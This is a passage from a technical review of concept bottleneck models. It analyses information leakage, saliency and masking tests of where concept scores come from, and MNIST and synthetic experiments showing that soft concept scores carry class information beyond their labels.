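| Only no. 8 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Only no. 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| All ten | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Across the ten concepts, the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while the true concept values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A perfect detector of concept 10 would output exactly what the radiologist recorded, giving an error of 0.80. The joint model's error was 0.44, about as good as that of Koh and colleagues' standard network, which was not constrained to match any concept. The joint model's single score must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept label lacks, which is called information leakage.

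One number can do this. Suppose a concept has only two labels, 0 for the two milder grades and 1 for the two more severe ones. An encoder could output 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 for the four grades. Every score is correct when rounded to the nearest label, but the label predictor can still tell all four grades apart. With a squared-error loss, these scores add at most 0.09 per X-ray to the concept loss, and joint training favors them if they reduce the class loss by more.

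The independent and sequential models, whose encoders are trained without the grade, had errors close to those for the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training caused the problem. They suggested that only independent training may meet all their criteria, because the sequential model also responds less well to corrections.

The sequential figures look a little too good, however. They are lower than the figures for the true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and equal for the tenth. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.01. One plausible reason is that a score is an estimate, so a badly worn knee may get a higher score for bone spurs than a healthy one even if the radiologist marked spurs in neither, and the label predictor can use the difference. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in the same year that sequential training can leak far more information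 than this.

With all ten concepts, the order reverses, and a predictor given their true values does much better than any of the models. The ten concepts nearly determine the grade, since radiologists use such signs to assign it. The main difficulty is reading the concepts from the X-ray. The predictor given true values is the same as an independent model with every concept corrected, so corrections could at best reduce that model's error from 0.44 to 0.16.

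Training with a single concept also makes leakage more likely, because the class loss can act through only one score. With ten concepts, joint training made the knee scores only slightly less accurate than sequential training did, and it predicted the grades no more accurately. The experiment shows that joint training can encode the grade in a concept score, but it is weak evidence of how much this happens in the full knee model.

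### Which concepts the species depend on

For the birds, Margeloiu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score how important each concept was to a model's label predictor. They then compared the scores between models using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none.

The label predictor trained on true concepts matched the sequential model with an $R^2$ of 0.47 and the joint model with an $R^2$ of 0.24. The sequential and joint models hardly matched each other ($R^2$ of 0.07). Margeloiu and colleagues infer that the scores serve as proxies for the species.

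That inference is weaker than the one from the knee X-rays. With 200 species and a fixed list of 112 labels for each, many different sets of weights can separate the species equally well, so two models can assign different importances to the same concept even if neither leaks. The two oriole models, which shared an encoder, differed in this way on yellow underparts. The low $R^2$ values are a good reason not to treat the importances as facts about birds.

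### Maps of the wing and the leg

Neither experiment shows where in the picture a concept score comes from. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for single concepts to check this. For "wing pattern" they averaged the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, and the averaged map covered the entire bird. For "leg colour" they tried the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and none of the three marked the leg. Independently trained models did no better than jointly trained ones.

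Furby and colleagues found that concepts with similar scores often have similar maps. For one photograph, the maps for "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" were nearly the same. A user who sees only the map for the breast may find it convincing, and would need to see the other two to notice that something is wrong.

But the saliency maps are doubtful, because Integrated Gradients gave mixed results in the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. A map that covers the whole bird may therefore reflect the method more than the encoder. Margeloiu and colleagues partly concede this, writing that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for the task.

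In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of a concept's positive saliency that falls inside the annotated part of the bird. The result varied with the saliency method. For the same type of bottleneck model, the share was 0.28 with GradCAM, 0.65 with Guided GradCAM and 0.22 with gradient times input. Guided GradCAM, which gave the highest share, is also one of the methods that failed the randomisation tests.

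On two other collections with part annotations, no method reached 0.25 with any model. The scores are low partly because the parts are small, and a map spread evenly over the picture would score no more than the part's share of the area. Still, with one exception, these models got at least 96 percent of the concept labels right on those collections, so predicting concepts accurately does not guarantee well-placed maps.

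### Hiding part of the picture

A more direct test is to change the image and see how the score changes. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show an image of a bird to which a bottleneck model assigned "grey forehead" with a probability of 86.4 percent. When they removed the bird's head, the probability fell only to 82.7 percent.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turned this into a systematic test. They define the local region of a concept as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it. A model respects localities if its score for a concept depends only on that region. Let $g_j(x)$ be the score for concept $j$ and $x^{-i}$ the image with the region of concept $i$ blacked out. The test compares two averages over all $k$ concepts:

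$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left|g_j(x^{-j}) - g_j(x)\right| \qquad\qquad U = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} \left|g_j(x^{-i}) - g_j(x)\right|$$

Here $S_j$ contains the concepts whose regions do not overlap with $j$'s region. $R$ is the average change in a concept's score when its own region disappears, and $U$ is the change when an unrelated region disappears. A good model has a large $R$ and a $U$ near zero.

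Raman and colleagues used the bird images, everyday scenes from the COCO collection with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", and artificial images with a triangle or a square in each of several positions. They also tested the concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number.

| Images | Model | $R$, own region hidden | $U$, unrelated region hidden |
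|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Shapes | Bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For the birds, which part was masked made almost no difference. With the tail blacked out, the model still predicted the same tail colour, presumably by inferring it from the rest of the bird. Large masks barely changed confident predictions about the tail, and filling the masks with an average colour instead of black did not alter the pattern.

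Kumar and Ahuja object that networks may react unpredictably to blanked-out patches. That objection is weaker here because the scores change so little, by about 0.11 for both kinds of mask. Even that small change may be a general reaction to black patches.

Raman and colleagues also ran a much harsher test. They searched for the pixel changes outside a concept's region that altered its score most:

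$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \left|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\right| \qquad \text{where } x' \text{ equals } x \text{ on the region of } j$$

They call this quantity locality leakage, although it measures sensitivity to the wrong pixels, not information about the class. They ran the search on the artificial shapes, where a triangle on the left does not help predict the shape on the right. All the models recognised every shape correctly, but the average change was at least 0.4, and over 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Early stopping, a penalty on large weights and training on manipulated images did not bring it below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

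The seven-layer bottleneck had the worst possible value in the search, 1.0, but did best in the masking test on the same kind of images, with 0.500 against 0.052. Someone trying to fool the network can do so by changing any part of the image, but when parts were simply masked, the network mostly relied on the right place. The CEM had a lower value in the search, 0.72, but reacted almost equally to both kinds of mask. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because of that lower value, a recommendation that seems doubtful given the masking results.

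They also calculated how well each concept score in the shape models predicted the other concepts. This impurity was low at every depth, between 0.05 and 0.10, while the sensitivity to wrong pixels varied widely. Leakage and the use of the wrong region are separate faults. Suppose an encoder computes "striped tail" from the head and gets exactly the labelled value for every bird. The score doesn't leak, because it contains no information beyond the label, but it is not evidence that the photograph shows a striped tail.

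### Concepts that always occur together

An encoder can only do this if the head is a reliable guide to the tail, which depends on the training data. Raman and colleagues express this as a bound. Take a concept $j$, such as "striped tail", and suppose the encoder already knows $s$ other facts about the bird. Each fact holds for at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and whenever it holds, it gives the right value for $j$ with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then a predictor that ignores the tail completely can achieve an error of

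$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that none of the facts holds, and this form of it requires the facts to occur independently. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the error is at most 17.5 percent with three such facts and 6.6 percent with six. The more concepts a dataset contains, and the more closely they are correlated, the less an encoder needs to use the right part of the image.

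Varied training data should therefore help. Raman and colleagues trained encoders on only some of the concept combinations, then compared the scores for a concept across images with the same label for it. The largest difference shrank as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, it fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes. This measure is imprecise on real photographs, because two striped tails can look different.

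In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained bottleneck models on 10,000 images of three-card poker hands. The concepts were the individual cards, and every labelled card was visible. When the hands varied, most concepts had between 70 and 80 percent of their positive relevance on the right card, compared with 30 to 40 percent in a network trained without concept labels.

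They then allowed only six fixed hands, so that the 2 and 4 of hearts, for example, always appeared together. The models still got 99.99 percent of the concept labels right, but for most cards the relevance no longer fell on the correct card. When two cards always appear together, an encoder can minimize the concept loss without learning which is which. An exception was the 4 of clubs, which belonged to two hands.

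These maps also come from a saliency method, but it gave very different results for the two kinds of hands, so it was not simply outlining everything in the picture. The good result did not fully carry over to real images. On chest X-rays, even the best concepts had on average less than 40 percent of their relevance inside the areas radiologists had outlined.

In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same list of concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species lists with what online workers had marked for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82 percent of the labels, so an encoder that reported only what each picture shows would fall well short of the 97 percent that Koh and colleagues measured. Some of the disagreement is due to careless workers, so 82 percent is not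 a strict limit, but even where the workers were certain, agreement rose only to 84 percent.

The workers' labels also carry too little information to explain the models' accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on these labels, and the best one reached 37.5 percent accuracy, while bottleneck models trained on the species lists reach more than 70 percent.

To see where the rest comes from, they built encoders that compute each concept score from a single image patch 33 pixels wide. The patch behind each score is known exactly, which avoids the trouble with saliency maps. When the encoder learned from the species lists, the patch lay close to the right part for 80 percent of the head concepts they checked, but only 18 percent of the body concepts. The encoder mostly used the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail, since the head is a good guide to the species.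 When it learned from the workers' labels, the figures were 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body. Tails and legs stayed below 10 percent.

Results from the same encoders confirm the suspicion about joint training. Adding the class loss let a simple classifier identify 55 percent of species from the concept scores, up from 43 percent, but concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent.

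If encoders simply output the usual attributes of each species, they should fail on birds with an unusual attribute. Alshami and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another. Six kinds of bottleneck model detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which is worse than chance.

One remedy is to train the encoder on images in which each concept's location is marked. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports that a model trained this way correctly located 83.8 percent of parts covering less than 1 percent of the image, compared with 39 to 52 percent for three models trained without marked regions. This method requires additional annotation. Saralajew and colleagues point out that without it, a person who looks at the beak and corrects the "curved beak" score may be changing a number that the label predictor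 has learned to use as evidence about the whole bird.

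## Odd or even digits predicted from irrelevant concepts

Leakage can occur even when the encoder never receives the class labels, so joint training, which Margeloiu and colleagues blamed, is not the only cause. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this at a machine learning workshop in 2021. They trained the encoder only on concepts irrelevant to the task and still got useful predictions from its scores.

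### Two concepts that never occur

The task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concept labels were therefore 0 for every image. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a label predictor given the true concept labels would be right 50 percent of the time.

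The encoder had two hidden layers of 128 units and produced one probability per concept. Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training. A second network of the same design predicted odd or even from the two probabilities and got 69 percent of the test images right.

This is the plainest form of leakage, because a label that is always 0 contains no information about the class. A predictor needs at least 0.11 bits of information to choose correctly between two equally likely classes 69 percent of the time. The true label "is a 4" provides about that much when all ten digits are present.

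To find out what information the scores contained, Mahinpei and colleagues used principal component analysis. Each image has 784 pixel values, so it is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and the analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. An image's position along that direction is its first principal component. The "is a 4" score correlated with this number at −0.72 and the "is a 5" score at −0.67, so each accounts for roughly half of its variation. A classifier given only this number predicted the class correctly 86 percent of the time.

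The result does not depend on which digits were selected. The paper calls its images a curated subset of MNIST and does not list the digits it kept, so they may have been easy ones. But Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and kept the other eight. Their average accuracy over ten runs was 67.3 percent, which fell to 50.5 percent when they rounded the scores to 0 or 1. Instead of using a second network, they gave each image the majority class of the three training images with the most similar scores, so the information must have been fairly easy to find.

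### How a score passes on more than yes or no

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result by distance. An encoder has a decision surface for each concept, the boundary at which its answer changes from no to yes, and the score depends on how far an image lies from that surface. For an encoder with a single linear layer this is exact:

$$\hat c = \sigma(w\cdot x + b) = \sigma\big(\lVert w\rVert\, d(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

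Here $d(x)$ is the distance from the image to the surface, negative on the "no" side, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. Rounding keeps only the sign of $d(x)$. The soft score also keeps the magnitude of $d(x)$, and therefore the image's position along the axis perpendicular to the surface. In a deep network the surface is curved and the relation is only approximate.

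An invented example with one feature shows how much this can matter. Let $x$ be spread evenly between −2 and 2. The concept is "$x$ is above 0", and the class is "yes" if $x$ is above 1 or below −1. Half of the positive values and half of the negative values belong to the class, so knowing the concept does not help, and a hard score gives 50 percent accuracy.

If the encoder outputs $\sigma(x)$, it detects the concept perfectly, since the output is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is present. But $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so a label predictor that predicts "yes" below 0.27 and above 0.73 is always right. Even a predictor with a single cut-off reaches 75 percent accuracy by predicting "yes" only above 0.73.

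The explanations that come with these predictions are useless because, although true, they don't describe the rule. The user learns that an image with $x = 1.5$ belongs to the class and has the concept (score 0.82), and that an image with $x = -1.5$ also belongs to the class but lacks the concept (score 0.18).

But a soft score can help predict the class only if the class varies along the axis that the encoder measures. If the class depended instead on a second feature unrelated to $x$, the score would contain no information about the class, however precisely one read it.

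Lockhart and colleagues ran a version of this example with four clusters of points in a plane. The clusters alternated between two classes from bottom to top. The concept separated the upper two clusters from the lower two and was unrelated to the class. Class predictions were 49.5 percent accurate with rounded concept scores and 85.6 percent accurate with soft scores.

### Reading accuracy as evidence for a concept

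The digits have 784 dimensions, which makes them hard to visualize, so Mahinpei and colleagues also built a dataset with two features, which they could plot. Each point has exactly one of three concepts, and there are 300 points per concept. The boundary between the two classes cuts across the concepts, and about 60 percent of the points belong to the larger class. As before, they trained the encoder first and then the label predictor.

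| Input to the label predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Concept scores with a sigmoid output | 89.5% |
| Concept scores with a linear output | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder with the linear output picked the right concept for only 87.0 percent of the points, yet its scores were much more useful than the true labels because it removed very little of the information in the two input features. Exactly one concept applies to each point, so the three scores lie on a plane and amount to two independent numbers, as many as there are input features. The drawings show that the points and the class boundary look much the same on this plane as they did before, only slightly bent.

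The first row shows that the three concepts lack much of the information needed to determine the class, although the last two rows alone would suggest that they contain nearly all of it. In a medical example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a model's score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well even if increased tremors and the disease were not strongly correlated in the data.

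The sigmoid row is further evidence against reading accuracy this way. The data and concepts were the same for both kinds of score, but accuracy differed by more than six percentage points. A sigmoid squeezes large logits together. If the encoder in the one-feature example output $\sigma(10x)$ instead of $\sigma(x)$, every value of $x$ above 0.53 would give a score that rounds to 1.00. A label predictor with unlimited precision could still separate the classes perfectly, but one given the scores rounded to two decimals would drop to about 76 percent accuracy. How much leaks therefore depends on the output function, the network's design and the details of training, which are all unrelated to tremors.

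Leakage is especially easy with two features and three scores, because the scores can encode the entire input. In the parity task, two scores cannot encode 784 independent pixel values, so that result needs a separate argument.

### What an encoder learns from labels that are always zero

The distance explanation assumes a surface that separates fours from other digits, but the parity encoder was never given a four. Every concept label in its training set was "no", so it could have reached a perfect concept loss by ignoring the image and outputting zero. It is therefore not obvious what its scores measured the distance from.

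For a linear encoder one can work this out. When the label is 0, the loss for one image is $-\log(1-\hat c)$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $\hat c$ itself, which is always positive. Every training step therefore pushes the logit down, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights and the constant by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat c_i\, x_i, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat c_i$$

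The step subtracts a weighted average of the training images from the weights, so the score falls fastest for images that overlap most with that average. These are mostly images with a lot of ink where digits usually have it.

Suppose all weights start at zero, so every score is 0.5, and the model takes one training step with $\eta = 0.1$. Suppose also that one digit fully covers 100 pixels and another 60, and that the average image has a brightness of 0.4 at all of these pixels. The digits' overlaps with the average image are 40 and 24. The logits become −0.05 × 41 = −2.05 and −0.05 × 25 = −1.25, and the scores become 0.11 and 0.22. Both scores round to "not a four", but the label predictor can now use them to distinguish heavy digits from thin ones. This helps it separate zeros from ones, because zeros are usually heavier.

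The decision surface of this small encoder lies where the overlap equals −1. Pixel values are never negative, so no possible image lies on it. The distance formula still holds, but it gives the distance from a surface unrelated to fours. Lockhart and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a two-dimensional test in which every concept label was 0. The encoder put its boundary outside the range of the points, and the scores still predicted the class with 98.1 percent accuracy, compared with 47.4 percent after rounding.

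The real encoder had hidden layers and random starting weights, so the calculation is only a guide to it. The calculation does fit well with the published finding that the "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores correlated with the first principal component in the same direction and almost equally strongly. One would expect this if the same constant label had pushed both scores down in the same way, whereas real detectors for two different digits would be less likely to match so closely. The paper links no code, and it gives the encoder's layers but not its training time on the constant labels, which should matter a great deal. Its appendix acknowledges that the concepts provided no additional information in this test and only let enough of the image through.

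So the parity test proves that a score can carry a concept's name, report "absent" correctly every time, and transmit something else. It does not measure how much a detector leaks once it has learned its concept. Two other runs come closer to that:

| Run | Encoder trained on | Tested on | Soft scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahinpei and colleagues | No 4s or 5s | No 4s or 5s | 69% | |
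| Lockhart and colleagues | No 3s or 4s | No 3s or 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Lockhart and colleagues | All digits | All digits | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| Marconato and colleagues | Only 4s and 5s | No 4s or 5s | about 64% | |

In the third row, the encoder had threes and fours to learn from. A perfect detector of these two digits would determine the class of a fifth of the images and leave the rest to chance, for an accuracy of 60 percent. The rounded scores gave almost that. The soft scores added fewer than five points, compared with almost 17 when the digits were missing. If the model got all the threes and fours right, it was right on only about 55 percent of the other digits. Presumably an encoder that has to recognise fours learns features specific to fours, and these carry less information about other digits than the amount of ink does. The soft scores still leak information, but the famous figure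 of 69 percent comes from a setting that makes the leak larger.

The last row is a different experiment, although its authors describe it as a replication. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) trained the encoder only on fours and fives, then gave it all the other digits. They report leakage of about 28 percent on a scale of $2\,|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12|$, or an accuracy of 64 percent. They call this consistent with the original result, which would be 38 percent on the same scale.

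Marconato and colleagues explain leakage as a domain shift, meaning that the test images come from a different source than the training images. An encoder trained only on fours and fives cannot represent an eight as neither, so it places the eight somewhere on its scale from four to five, and that position happens to be informative about whether the digit is odd or even. This explains their own run well, but it cannot explain the other three, where training and test images contained the same digits.

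### Concepts drawn at random

If scores can be useful without any connection to their names, it should be possible to drop the names altogether. Mahinpei and colleagues did this with another subset of MNIST, 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 for training and the same again for testing. For each concept they drew a random weight $a_k$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel and a random threshold $t$, and labelled an image "true" if

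$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_{784}\,x_{784} < t$$

Geometrically, this is a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space of images in two. They picked each threshold between the smallest and largest sums in the training set, so that every hyperplane passed through the data. Then they predicted odd or even, once from the 0-or-1 concepts and once from the probabilities output by an encoder trained on those concepts. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

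| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99 percent accuracy. With 100 meaningless soft concepts, the model had recovered most of the predictive information in the pixels.

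The hard column is more surprising because a single 0 or 1 cannot contain a distance, but many of them together can locate an image. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) describes how $m$ hyperplanes divide the data into at most $2^m$ cells, each identified by a list of $m$ binary values. Ten hyperplanes can produce up to 1,024 different lists. If the cells are small, the images in each cell resemble each other and mostly share a class.

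Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, proved a precise version for hyperplanes that pass through the origin in random directions. Let $d(x,y)$ be the angle between two points divided by 180 degrees. With enough hyperplanes, the following holds for every pair of points at once, with high probability:

$$\left|\,\frac{\text{number of hyperplanes between } x \text{ and } y}{m} - d(x,y)\,\right| \le \delta$$

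If two images are at an angle of 36 degrees, each random hyperplane has a 20 percent chance of passing between them. About 20 answers in 100 will therefore differ, and counting the differences gives a fair estimate of the angle. The number of hyperplanes needed depends on the permitted error $\delta$ and on what Plan and Vershynin call the effective dimension of the data, which can be far below the number of pixels. Handwritten digits vary in relatively few ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of loops, so a modest number of yes-or-no answers captures much of how they differ.

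The theorem does not quite fit the experiment, because Mahinpei and colleagues drew all their weights between 0 and 1. With no negative weights, their hyperplanes cover only a limited range of directions. An image with 100 fully inked pixels has an expected sum of 50, with a standard deviation of 2.9 across draws of the weights. For an image with 60 such pixels, the expected sum is 30, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The amount of ink affects the sum much more than the draw of weights does, so nearly every one of these random concepts amounts to "this digit has less than a certain amount of ink".

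The amount of ink is relevant to whether a digit is even, because a 0 or a 6 usually takes more ink than a 1 or a 7. *MNIST Digit Recognition* (2016), a blogger's analysis of the same images, found average brightness somewhat useful for picking out ones but not very helpful otherwise. That still matters here because ones are half of the odd digits in this task.

It also explains why hard accuracy levels off. Ten thresholds on the amount of ink divide its range into eleven intervals, not $2^{10}$ cells, and once the intervals are narrow, further thresholds add little. Between 50 and 100 concepts, hard accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points. Hyperplanes in truly random directions would probably have done better.

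Soft scores avoid this limit. If two scores both measure mostly ink, the label predictor can subtract one from the other. The ink nearly cancels, leaving a weighted sum of pixels, with both positive and negative weights, that depends on the digit's shape. With 100 slightly different scores, the predictor can use many such differences, but they are lost when the scores are rounded.

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the hard column that leakage may be a problem whatever form the scores take, while Lockhart and colleagues regard it as purely a symptom of soft scores. They disagree largely about what "leakage" means. A hard score that equals the true concept label cannot carry information that the label lacks, so it does not leak by the usual definition, which Espinosa Zarlenga also uses. The hard column shows that a long list of concept labels can describe an image well even if none of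 the concepts means anything. Good accuracy from 100 hard concepts therefore doesn't prove that the designer chose the right ones.

### From digits to photographs

The distance mechanism is not specific to digits, since any network that outputs a smoothly varying score for each image can convey more than a yes or no. Digits are a favourable case, though, in how much information a given number of scores conveys.

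Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours to estimate how many variables it takes to describe the images in common collections. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used, but the order of the three was the same at every setting. The absolute numbers are less certain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to images of the digit 1, for which experts expect a value between 8 and 11, and got results from 7.9 to 84.7.

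If the order is right, two scores or ten random hyperplanes would capture much less of a photograph than of a digit. A single direction in pixel space also seems unlikely to separate 200 bird species nearly as well as one direction separated odd from even digits. But a typical bird model has 112 scores instead of two, and its encoder is a deep network whose internal features already sort images by content, so more useful information is available to the scores.

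The results of Koh and colleagues provide a rough check on leakage in real images. The label predictor of their sequential bird model trained on logits and could have used any information in them, yet the model was no more accurate than the independent one. Sequential scores did slightly better than the true values only in the single-concept knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues. Judging by accuracy alone, leakage appears to have been small in these models without joint training.

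In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) compared soft and hard bottlenecks on photographs, this time with joint training. Soft scores raised class accuracy from 67.3 to 67.5 percent on the birds, from 68.8 to 69.6 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 38.0 to 39.3 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These gains are much smaller than the 19 points in the parity test.

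But a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the scores are free of leaked information. The bird concepts can already separate the species, so even a large amount of leaked information would add little accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues exposed leakage by choosing concepts that were useless for the task, and the equivalent for photographs is to make the concept labels useless.

Park did this by shuffling the labels, so that each training photograph received the concept list of another. The labels kept their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer described the images. On CIFAR-100, a hard bottleneck trained on the shuffled labels fell to 1.0 percent accuracy, which is exactly chance. A label-free bottleneck takes its concept labels from a model that matches images with text, and it passes continuous scores to the label predictor. With the shuffled labels, it reached 65.3 percent,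 about the same as with the real ones.

This leak is far larger than the one in the digits, and it occurs in a model that people might use. It is probably larger because the concept layer of such a model sits directly on the features of a large trained network. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random concepts keep the classes separable, with high probability, once there are about as many concepts as feature dimensions. The label-free model also rescales its scores before classifying, so small differences between them become large.

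The hard bottleneck's result differs from that of the random hyperplanes, where meaningless hard concepts gave 78 percent, because the labels differ. Each hyperplane label is arbitrary, but it is computed from the image and describes something about it, usually the amount of ink. A shuffled label describes a different photograph, so an encoder can do no better than output each concept's overall frequency for every image. After rounding, all images have the same concept values.

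## Missing concepts, spare units and decorrelated units

In the parity test, the concepts had nothing to do with the class. Designers of real concept bottlenecks more often have a list of relevant concepts that leaves something out, like the orange of the oriole. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with a known missing concept to test whether an extra, unlabeled unit would learn it and leave the named units encoding only their own concepts. In a second experiment, they tested a method that stops units from correlating with each other.

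### Two signs out of three

Each example in this task is built from three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ rather than an image. The numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The concepts are their signs (such as "$x$ is positive"), and the class is "yes" if at least two of the three are positive. The model gets seven inputs, which are $w + \sin w$ and $w + \cos w$ for each number $w$, and the sum of the three squares. Each of the first six always increases with $w$, so it determines $w$, although Mahinpei and colleagues call these functions non-invertible. A good encoder can therefore get every sign right.

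Suppose the designer lists only the signs of $x$ and $y$. In a quarter of the examples both are positive and the class is "yes", and in another quarter both are negative and the class is "no". In the remaining half the two signs differ, so $z$ decides, and a predictor that doesn't know $z$ can only guess. The best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$$

The best possible AUC follows in the same way. Half of the "yes" examples have two positive known signs, half of the "no" examples have two negative ones, and the rest of both groups have mixed signs. A random "yes" example therefore outranks a random "no" example unless both are mixed, in which case they tie. Ties occur in a quarter of the pairs and count as half, so the AUC is $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$.

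A network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the true signs of $x$ and $y$ reached exactly these values, 75 percent and 0.875. They nevertheless give the maximum accuracy as about 83 percent, reasoning that two thirds of the information is available and that the missing third can be guessed correctly half of the time. This is a mistake, because two known signs determine the label for half of the examples, not two thirds.

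They then trained a bottleneck jointly on 2,000 examples, with one unit for $x$, one for $y$ and none for $z$. It reached an AUC of 0.999 in predicting the class. Its accuracy stayed above 90 percent for every $\lambda$ up to 0.1, so the two units must have also passed on the sign of $z$. With a large $\lambda$, the model was much less accurate than an ordinary network.

Training on the class loss must have caused this leak by making the encoder mix $z$ into the score. The distance mechanism from the parity test does not explain it, because a score that depended only on $x$ would reveal how far $x$ is from zero but nothing about $z$, which is independent of $x$. The experiment therefore supports what Margeloiu and colleagues said about joint training, but it adds no evidence against sequential training.

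### How two units hold three signs

An invented set of scores for "$x$ is positive" shows how little the mixing costs:

| Sign of $x$ | Sign of $z$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.9 |
| + | − | 0.7 |
| − | + | 0.3 |
| − | − | 0.1 |

Every score is correct when rounded, and a label predictor can read both signs from it. The logarithmic loss of these scores averages 0.23 per example, compared with zero for perfect scores. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that adds 0.023 to the total loss. Not knowing $z$ adds far more, because guessing with even odds in half of the examples gives an average class loss of 0.35.

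To find such mixtures, Mahinpei and colleagues used their AUC check, in which a pure unit scores near 0.5 for every sign but its own. They did this for the model with two units, for one with all three concepts, and for one with two named units and a spare. These are the results at $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Model | Unit | AUC for $x$ | AUC for $y$ | AUC for $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | $x$ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
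| | $y$ | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| | $z$ | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two concepts | $x$ | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | $y$ | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Two concepts and a spare unit | $x$ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | $y$ | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | spare | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

An AUC of 0.75 for the missing sign is close to the maximum. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one example with positive $z$ and one with negative $z$, that the scores put in the right order. With the invented scores, $x$ has the same sign in half of these pairs, and all of those are ordered correctly. In the other half, the sign of $x$ determines the order, which is right half of the time. The AUC is therefore 0.75, even though $z$ can be determined exactly from the score. For any unit, the AUCs for two independent, balanced concepts cannot add up to more than 1.75, because an example with only $x$ positive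 and one with only $z$ positive cannot each score higher than the other. The sum was 1.72 for each unit of the two-concept model.

The first model leaked more than expected. It was trained with labels for all three concepts, which fully determine the class, so leakage wasn't needed to predict it. Its units still predicted each other's concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Information about the class probably accounts for most of this. A unit that ranks $x$ perfectly, and also ranks "yes" above "no" among examples with the same sign of $x$, has an AUC of 0.625 for $y$. Joint training rewards an encoder for making the label predictor's task easier, even when the concepts alone are enough to predict the class.

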